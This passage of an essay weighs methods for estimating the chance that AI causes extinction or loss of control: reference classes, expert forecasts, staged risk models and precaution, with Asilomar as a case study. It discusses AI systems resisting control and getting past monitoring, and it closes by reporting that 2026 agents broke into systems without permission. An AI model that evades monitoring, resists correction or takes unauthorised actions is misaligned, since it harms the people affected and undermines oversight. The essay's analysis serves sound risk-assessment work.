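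Freitas-Groff tried to do this with reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task, and he considered versions that do so better than people. Depending on how he combined the classes, he estimated the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He calls the work rough and doesn't recommend treating his figures as final.

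### Five substitutes for a record

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable species | Share that died out | 6.69% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | Chance that such an invention causes extinction | 3.94% |
| Cars, drugs and meat | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that AI kills 8 billion people | 0.0718% |
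| Other known threats, such as asteroids | Chance that they cause human extinction | 0.00539% |

The highest average is about 1,240 times the lowest.

The species class compares people facing AI to the animals that were already there when humans arrived. About half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans reached them. To allow for intelligent species that do no such damage, Freitas-Groff divided this figure by eight, the number of living great ape species, because he knew of no extinctions caused by the other great apes. This gives 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. His 6.69% is a weighted average of figures like these, adjusted for how much an AI might do in fifty years. He gives 8.24% later in the document, so even the average is uncertain.

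Dividing by the number of apes is hard to justify. People worry about AI because it may become far more intelligent than humans, and humans are the only ape to have gained that kind of advantage over other animals. The harmlessness of gorillas is therefore weak evidence that AI will be safe. But the undivided 50% has a problem too, because people design AI systems and can test them, an influence that mammoths never had over humans.

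The class of known threats includes only dangers whose probability somebody has worked out from data or physics. The highest probability in it, 0.056% over fifty years, is for a bioterrorist attack that kills everyone, and it comes from extending a curve fitted to much smaller attacks. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably gives too low an estimate of the risk from AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI with a reason to kill people might look for survivors.

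He trusts the other classes less. For AI systems so far, he fitted several statistical curves to the deaths in the AI Incident Database. Some curves gave a yearly chance of zero for 8 billion deaths, and another gave about 1 in 10,000. None passed a test of fit to the data, so there was no good reason to prefer one. For products, the estimates run from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, down to about 2 in 10 billion, the chance that recalled meat kills someone. This class adds almost nothing, because a car recall has so little in common with the end of humanity.

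### How the weights decide the answer

Freitas-Groff combined the classes by starting from equal weights, reducing them where two figures measured much the same thing, and sometimes using his own judgement about which comparisons were better. He gave the species class the most weight, the known threats the next most, and the rest far less.

His weighted average for fifty years is 3.75%. His geometric average uses the same evidence but gives small figures more influence, and it comes to 0.032%, less than a hundredth as large.

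A simpler calculation, using only the species class and the known threats, shows how much the weights matter. The figure for known threats is so small that the result is roughly 6.69% multiplied by the weight on the species class. Equal weights give 3.3%, and a weight of 10% on species gives 0.7%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much an AI resembles a new species, and none of the data help to judge that.

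### Counting inventions that did not kill everyone

The class of past inventions seems the most natural one, since AI is an invention. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that could have looked like a threat to humanity at the time. None of them caused extinction. He then applied Jeffreys's formula, which for *n* inventions and no extinctions gives:

*estimated chance* = 1/(2*n* + 2)

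The result depends on what he counts as one case. The numbers of cases below are the ones his percentages imply:

| Method of counting | Cases | Estimated chance of extinction | Chance at which so clean a record would be only 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention separately | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each category of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| A number inferred from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | About 7 | 6.33% | 49% |

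The estimate rises tenfold from the first row to the last, although both rows have zero extinctions. The whole estimate therefore comes from the half-failure that the formula adds. Laplace's formula would give 9.1% for the nine categories.

Counting each invention separately is right if each was an independent test of whether technology can wipe us out. If inventions of the same type all carried about the same danger, we learned little more from surviving the later ones than from surviving the first, so counting by category is better. Repeated tests of an AI agent on the same tasks raise the same problem, but with inventions nobody can check how similar the trials were.

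The last column shows that the record rules out little. With nine cases, even if each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would be a 1% chance that we'd have survived them all. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his estimates from inventions as something like an upper bound, because they ignore other evidence, such as how long humans have survived.

### Loss of control is harder to define

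Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources now available to people an AI might come to control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%, much higher than his figures for extinction. He based them on the share of land that humans use, the share of the economy that governments and companies control, forecasts of automation, and how often a major invention has transformed the world.

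These figures are a poor guide to loss of control. American government spending is about 44% of national income, but voters can change the government. An AI could likewise run a large share of the economy while people kept the power to replace it. It could also control very little and still be impossible to switch off. Anyone estimating loss of control needs to specify what people would no longer be able to do.

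### The case against giving a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give such estimates no weight. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction through AI.

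They accept that no event has one correct reference class, and that this is a bigger problem for some events than for others. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political upheavals are harder to estimate, though a country leaving the euro still resembles other failed negotiations. Extinction through AI, they argue, is far harder. A forecaster is mainly unsure whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and the extinction of the mammoths and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about either.

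Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from giant asteroids based on the record of small ones, but no comparable theory relates the power of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it.

That leaves judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

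| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument among well-informed people changed few minds and did not bring the two groups together, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The forecasts predate several generations of AI systems, so today's forecasters might answer differently, but it is hard to see why their numbers would be better founded without new evidence.

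Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, not to producing them as research or to companies using them privately. They argue that a government that restricts people owes them a reason they can examine, and that "experts feel that the risk is 3%" doesn't meet that standard. This is a good argument against relying on a survey average. It is weaker against a forecast that comes with its reference classes, weights and arithmetic, because people can dispute each of those.

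### Can a track record show whom to trust?

When forecasters can't explain their numbers, a good track record isn't enough reason to trust their forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

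F is plainly better, but it would take a very large number of forecasts for their scores to show it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and require a 95% chance that F comes out ahead. This takes about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to the actual outcome. It takes about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

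These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and chance differences between the two sets of questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If every question were about an event that unlikely, about 1,000 would be enough. So the scoring rules can in principle detect this kind of error, given enough rare events with known outcomes.

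For AI catastrophes, we don't have those events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million. If 300 comparable dangers had passed harmlessly, the first forecaster would look wrong, because a 1% risk each time would leave only a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 300. But we'd have to agree on which dangers were comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that prediction, because a record on elections doesn't show whether someone can predict alien landings.

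They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who thinks it that powerful may well fear that the change will be for the worse. Many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also punishes very low forecasts severely if the event happens. A forecaster who said one in a million then scores 9.2 points lower than one who said 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 1% scores only about 0.01 points lower, so a forecaster who is unsure will lean towards the higher figure.

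The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, though hard to measure. The point about scoring is weaker. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 10%, and that it is otherwise negligible, should report about 1%. That is far above the risk she considers most likely, but it correctly averages over her uncertainty, and people making decisions usually need that average.

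### What a wide range can still do

Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep proposing different reference classes without agreeing, but he replies that the exercise at least shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. By his account, only the effect of humans on megafauna supports a chance of extinction well above one half. A person who says one in a billion is claiming that AI is much safer than large asteroids usually are. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure in *The Precipice* (2020) for impacts by asteroids more than 10 kilometres across works out to about 1 in 3 million over fifty years of an average century.

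Anyone whose estimate falls outside the range should therefore explain why. But the range only shows how far one careful person's answer moved when he changed his method. It isn't a confidence interval, and the truth may well lie outside it.

A second reply is that a government has to make decisions even when it has no estimate of the risk. If it lets a company release a system, it is treating the risk as acceptable, and if it forbids the release, it is treating the risk as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. Better reporting of incidents might be such a policy. But this doesn't help with deciding whether to build a particular system, since the right answer may depend on whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

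Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, saying that these would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented beneath their essay that uncertainty about the risk applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction raises it. The essay defers its argument for the claim, which needs a better basis than the forecasts the essay criticises and may have one.

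Another reader pointed out a problem that both sides tend to miss: "the chance that AI causes extinction" is unclear until the forecaster says what precautions people will take. We can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, and then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells. Two forecasters who report 1% and 10% may agree about the technology but disagree about how careful its builders will be.

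### Splitting the disaster into steps

Even if a disaster has never happened, some of the steps leading to it may have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this idea to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that specify an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate.
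3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past attacks.
4. Choose evidence of what AI systems can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how those abilities would change each part.
6. Combine the parts by simulation, carrying the uncertainty through to the result.

For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

*yearly damage* = *attackers* × *attempts per attacker* × *chance of success* × *damage per success*

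Suppose fifty groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack must pass three stages, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. That makes ten successful attacks a year, and at $2 million each, they cause $20 million in damage. If AI lets each group make six attempts a year and raises the chance of passing the second stage to 60%, the yearly damage rises to $45 million. We can also trace the increase to its sources, since the extra attempts and the better odds at the second stage each multiply the damage by 1.5.

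The experts first give their estimates alone, then discuss them and revise. To check whether reviewers would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past cases.

The method depends on those cases, but there are none for loss of control, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such scenarios have no baseline. Criminals attacked computers before AI existed, so an analyst can ask how much AI adds, but humans could not have lost control of AI systems before those systems existed. Murray and colleagues have also tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks.

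We could still try to divide a loss of control into stages. For instance:

1. A developer builds a system capable of resisting human control: 50%.
2. The system pursues an aim that its developer didn't intend: 20%.
3. It gets past the monitoring: 10%.
4. People fail to stop it before the damage becomes permanent: unknown.

These probabilities are invented too. The first three multiply to 1%. Tests and incidents involving weaker systems offer some evidence about the second and third stages, but none has gone through the fourth. If the fourth stage's probability is between 0.1% and 50%, the overall probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200. The analysts who studied the Shuttle's O-rings had the same difficulty, because no backup ring had ever failed. Dividing the problem into stages leaves the uncertainty in place but shows that most of it comes from the fourth.

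Multiplying the probabilities of stages can also make a disaster look much too unlikely. Suppose a disaster needs five stages, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. Now suppose half of all possible systems would get through each stage 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time. Each stage still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all five is almost 30%. AI systems may well vary in this way, because the abilities that help at one stage tend to help at the others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models treat such factors as independent. Accounting for the connections is laborious, since ten factors have 45 pairs.

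The models also leave out any path that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop thought many current methods, in effect, give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can justify a precaution, but it can't show that a system is safe. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably understates the total risk when rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

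Nobody can check such a model against a catastrophe that hasn't occurred, and waiting for one would defeat its purpose. But we can still test parts of it. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that some criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI systems master a particular test of hacking skill. Security firms should be able to see whether that happens. If it doesn't, we should trust the model's other estimates less.

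Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Where the models' results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. The models may still support the same decision. For example, two models' estimates of a risk could differ a hundredfold, while both models show that better monitoring reduces the risk more than slower release does.

### A normal technology or a space probe?

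Much of the dispute about extinction is over what AI resembles. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but they take decades to spread, which gives people time to find and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, the class that gives 6.69% in Freitas-Groff's table is irrelevant, and past inventions are a better guide.

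They use the comparison to support a general expectation, not a probability, so it doesn't contradict their view that no reference class can provide a probability. But the comparison assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether advanced AI systems will work around safety measures. Electricity has no aims and cannot do this. Classing AI with electricity doesn't settle the question, any more than classing it with invading species does.

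Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, chose a different set of precedents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare making such a system safe to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers cannot bring a probe back for repair once it has left Earth. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for the one case the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI combines these difficulties, and that people can no longer correct a mistake in a system's design once it is powerful enough to overcome human resistance.

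The comparison concerns the causes of failure, which is usually the best basis for choosing a class, but it doesn't by itself support near-certainty. NASA later estimated that the first Shuttle flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, and reactors have melted down about once in 1,450 reactor-years. Those rates would be alarming for a disaster that could kill everyone, but they are far from 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers understand rockets and reactors much better than anyone understands the inside of an AI system. That may be true, but then most of their confidence comes from an argument about how AI works, and little of it from the engineering record.

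Critics reply that developers release AI models one after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learn from what goes wrong, rather than staking everything on a single launch. Freitas-Groff has some loosely related evidence that gradual change is safer. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, 11% to 26% died out. But those animals had a very long time to adapt, while AI developers release new models every few months.

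Gradual development helps only if weaker systems reveal the faults that matter and somebody then fixes them. Let *d* be the chance that the first system able to overpower people would have a disastrous fault if nobody had learned anything from its predecessors. Let *s* be the chance that the fault showed up earlier in a milder form, and *f* the chance that developers then fixed it:

*chance of disaster* = *d*(1 − *sf*)

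If *d* is 30%, and *s* and *f* are both 90%, the chance of disaster is 5.7%. If *s* falls to 20%, the chance of disaster rises to 24.6%. The result is the same if the warnings appear 90% of the time but developers fix the fault in only 20% of those cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares think *s* is low for the faults that matter most, because a system that has no chance of taking control gives little evidence of what it would do if it had one. The critics think *s* is high, since systems that resist control would probably do so clumsily before they could do it well. Developers could collect some evidence by checking how many of the serious faults they find in each new model had already appeared in the previous one. If nearly all had, the critics' position would be stronger, though the test can't cover a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to take control.

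A high *s* would still leave the question of *f*. NASA and Thiokol saw eroded O-rings on several flights before Challenger and kept launching.

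## Turning a failure rate into a decision to build or wait

Even an accurate failure rate isn't enough to decide whether to build or wait. A 1 in 100 chance of failure is excellent for a spam filter but intolerable for an airliner. The decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do, what would be lost by waiting, and how much safer the system would be after the wait.

People who urge caution may be asking for quite different things:

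- Not building: the builder gives up the system and all its benefits.
- Pausing: the builder stops for a fixed time, or until something specific happens.
- Building at small scale: the builder makes few copies or admits few users, so that a failure does less damage.
- Restricting use: the builder keeps the system away from the most dangerous tasks.
- Requiring evidence first: work continues, but the builder can't release the system until it passes a test.

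An argument for one of these may not support the others. If agents often misuse access to bank accounts, that is a good reason to deny them that access but a much weaker reason not to build agents.

### When waiting pays

Waiting pays if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

*probability of failure* × *share of the risk removed* × *loss* > *cost of waiting*

Suppose a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, and a delay would cost 5 and halve the risk. If the probability of failure is 2%, the expected loss is 20 and waiting reduces it by 10, which is more than the delay costs. If the probability is 0.2%, the expected loss is 2 and waiting reduces it by only 1, which is less than the delay costs. Building now and waiting break even at a probability of 1%.

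Two defensible reference classes could easily give the 2% and the 0.2%, so the choice of class can reverse the decision. But a disagreement between 2% and 20% wouldn't matter here, because waiting is the better choice at both rates. Working out the break-even probability first therefore helps, because the assessor then only needs to know which side of it the true rate is on. For human extinction from AI, estimates based on reference classes have ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which includes most break-even points anyone might propose.

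An assessor who thinks 2% and 0.2% equally likely should use their average, 1.1%. Waiting then saves 5.5 and just pays.

The share of the risk that a delay removes matters as much as the failure rate, but people argue about it less. If the delay removed a fifth of the risk instead of half, it would save only 4 at a failure rate of 2%, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore explain how people will use it to make the system safer.

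The same method can compare several kinds of caution. Suppose the system is worth 50 to its users, and a separate monitor would cost 0.5 and remove 30% of the risk. The last two columns add the cost of each choice to the expected loss that remains:

| Choice | Cost | Risk removed | Total if the risk is 2% | Total if the risk is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0% | 20 | 2 |
| Build with a monitor | 0.5 | 30% | 14.5 | 1.9 |
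| Delay | 5 | 50% | 15 | 6 |
| Never build | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Building with the monitor is better than building without it at either estimate, so people who disagree about the reference class can still agree to install it. Never building is better than building now only if the risk is above 5%.

A society might reasonably pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. But a society that does this should say how much more than the expected loss it will pay, or it could justify any expense.

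### Losses that cannot be undone

Someone who waits can still build later, but someone who builds may be unable to undo the damage. The calculation so far leaves out this difference because it treats the decision as if people could make it only once. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the difference gives waiting extra value if people expect to learn something in the meantime. Their example was a wilderness that development would permanently destroy.

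Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 60 but flood a valley that has a 60% chance of being worth nothing and a 40% chance of being worth 120. The valley's expected value is 48, so building now has an expected gain of 12, which makes the dam look worthwhile.

Suppose that waiting ten years forgoes 10 in benefits but reveals what the valley is worth. The builder will then go ahead only if the valley is worthless. This gives a 60% chance of gaining 50, or 30 on average, so waiting is much better than building now. If the builder expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 2. Economists call the difference of 28 quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. It doesn't depend on the builder disliking risk.

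The result changes if engineers can drain the reservoir and restore the valley for 10. Because the mistake can be reversed, building now is then worth 36 on average, ignoring the ten years without the valley. So the case for waiting is strongest when the damage would be permanent and people will learn something during the delay. But delay can also cause permanent losses, since a patient who dies while regulators test a drug can't benefit from what they learn.

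### Learning by building

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that people can learn while they wait. The engineer Henry Petroski argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that engineers learned much of what they know about safety from things they built that failed. A bridge that stands doesn't show how close it is to falling. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. Engineers then began testing models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels. If they had waited to build such bridges until they understood the danger, they might have waited a long time.

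Nuclear power provides some evidence for this. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of AI, reports that at first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and small experiments, which slowed learning about how to build plants cheaply and safely. The group describes a similar problem in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

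Petroski's argument holds only if failures are survivable and informative. The Tacoma Narrows collapse killed no people, it was filmed, and engineers could apply the lesson to other bridges. A failure is much less informative if investigators can't find its cause, or if the next system works so differently that the cause no longer matters.

Survival is the more important condition. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month. New procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. This halves the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, it only delays the catastrophe by about a month.

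Engineers can sometimes learn about such a disaster from something they can measure safely. Grace's example is the ocean current that warms Europe, which could stop. If we were confident that its chance of stopping depended on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, we could measure our progress without seeing the current stop.

Building at small scale is another way to keep failures survivable, but it works only if the danger grows with the number of systems. For example, two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case building only one would be little protection.

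### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which in its simplest form is "better safe than sorry". Its versions differ so much that two people who both support it may want opposite policies. Sunstein sets out four that the lawyer Richard Stewart distinguished:

| Version | What it requires when serious harm is possible but uncertain |
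|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Governments should not refuse to regulate merely because the harm is uncertain |
| Margin of safety | Activity should stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | Builders must use the best available technology unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | Governments must ban the activity unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk |

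The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement, is close to the first version. It states that uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

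Sunstein accepts the weak versions and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify warning the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He rejects the strong versions because precautions carry risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, so a rule against every action that might cause serious harm would forbid both nuclear power and the ban on it.

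His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how uncertain the benefits of a precaution can be. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, or between $1.8 million and $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would force some local water systems to close and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic.

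Any risk that waiting creates counts against waiting. In the earlier example, waiting saved 10 at a failure rate of 2% and lost 5. If the delay also created a 0.6% chance that a less careful rival would build first and cause the same loss as a failure would, that would add an expected loss of 6, and the total loss of 11 would exceed the saving.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to research a product's dangers before anyone is hurt. He argues that it still leaves room for trade-offs and some risk. This answers the charge of paralysis well, and firms are usually better placed than the public to do the research. But the principle's effect depends on how much proof the law requires. No practical test can show that software will fail less than once in a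 billion hours, so requiring such proof from testing alone would amount to a ban.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced this choice in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, had telephoned Berg in 1971 to object to his plans, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg consulted colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

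In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, so many more laboratories could do it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how a committee under Berg responded in July 1974 by asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance gene of a kind their species didn't already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. The committee also advised against "lightly" joining other animal DNA to plasmids.

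Nobody enforced the moratorium, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory observed it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* for it to last until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. That was a weak condition, because an attempt to evaluate a hazard can fail.

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the work. They had little data on the dangers. On the last evening, a law professor frightened many of them by explaining who might be liable if somebody got hurt. The conference voted to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep postponing a few experiments. Some rules required physical barriers, and others required strains of *E. coli* that supposedly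 couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists learned more about the modified organisms. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most of these experiments were by then unregulated, and that students at good high schools were doing some of them.

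People learned little about the hazards during the pause, which lasted only about seven months. It gave them time to agree on rules, and most of the knowledge came later, from experiments under those rules. The biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, asked how anyone could have found out the truth without experimenting and taking at least a small risk. Asilomar supports both Petroski and the people who wanted to pause, because the scientists stopped briefly, found ways to limit the damage from a failure, and then learned by experimenting.

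### Three explanations for the absence of disaster

Berg and Singer, who had both helped organise Asilomar, wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident. One explanation for this record is that the fear was mistaken. Berg and Singer wrote that nearly everyone had come to agree with the scientists who had seen no danger. Biologists discovered that genes move between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. Grace adds that scientists already knew that mutant organisms were unusually weak.

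Another explanation is that the caution worked. If so, accidents should have become more common as the NIH relaxed the rules. Suppose one experiment in 100,000 would have caused an accident without precautions, and scientists did a million experiments after the rules were relaxed. We would expect about ten accidents, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. The special strains of *E. coli* also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, so one of the main safeguards was weaker than it looked. For the experiments that the NIH deregulated, this is strong evidence that the precautions weren't what prevented disaster. It doesn't cover experiments that remained restricted or that nobody did.

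The record may also be too short to reveal a rare danger. By the rule of three, three million experiments without an accident give an upper limit of one accident per million. If the true rate were one in ten million, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no accidents in three million experiments. But if each accident killed 100,000 people, that rate would mean an average of one death per 100 experiments, an unacceptable toll. The accident count alone can't rule out such a rate, and what biologists have learned about how genes and bacteria behave is a better reason to think the true rate is far lower.

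For ordinary laboratory work, the first explanation is the most convincing. The third still matters for other uses of the technology. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that the thinking from Asilomar equated safety with containment, which no longer necessarily applies to organisms meant for release, such as modified crops. A clean laboratory record is weaker evidence about the safety of those organisms.

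The pause could have been justified even if the fear was mistaken. Scientists who wanted caution only had to believe that disaster was likely enough to warrant a short delay. The delay also sacrificed fairly little. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says that nobody had yet found a practical application for the techniques. No patient therefore lost an existing treatment. The later rules and arguments were more burdensome. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. Distillations reports that when a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 about his decision to speak out, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but he didn't know whether he would do it again.

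Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists would stop if the danger were greater. Grace reports that many of the scientists involved thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. They also wanted to avoid outside regulation and get back to work. They gave up a few experiments for a few months, which doesn't show that they would have abandoned the field.

### Technologies that societies declined

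Societies have sometimes held back technologies for much longer than seven months. AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives these estimates for the three cases it has investigated:

| Technology | What held it back | Estimated value lost |
|---|---|---|
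| Geoengineering | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Political decisions and local opposition, which accidents strengthened | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Covid vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

These figures are very rough. The group's own summary puts the cost of avoiding nuclear power at up to tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and the figure for geoengineering assumes that it would work, which nobody has tested at scale. The losses from waiting can be as hard to estimate as the failure rate. But the cases do show that opposition can hold back a technology even when the possible gains are enormous.

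The cases AI Impacts lists can't show how often restraint happens, because AI Impacts went looking for them. The list also includes candidates that AI Impacts hasn't investigated, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, and some of these may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons. Verfassungsblog gives examples of delays that had little to do with safety. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and people in England put off building mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

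Decisions not to build AI systems are hard to study. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders rarely see the choices developers make before release. A list of AI failures therefore leaves out systems that developers abandoned because they looked dangerous. If developers abandon many such systems, the failure rate of released ones will understate the risk of building systems without this screening.

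AI Impacts suggests that regulators may be too cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. A company can have the opposite bias, because it keeps much of the profit while other people bear much of the harm. In the earlier example, a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss of 1,000 but the whole delay cost of 5 will build when the risk is 2%, because waiting saves it only 1, although waiting would be better overall. A regulator who takes the blame for the whole loss but feels only a hundredth of the cost of delay will wait even when the risk is 0.2%.

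## A worked judgement: the AI agent incidents of 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said that their agents had broken into systems without permission. Anyone deciding how cautiously to treat the next, more capable agent has to judge this record. Here, a failure is an action an agent takes against a real person or organisation, outside its task and without permission. This includes unsuccessful attempts, or near misses, but excludes factual mistakes and ordinary bugs, which have different causes.

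### What the agents did

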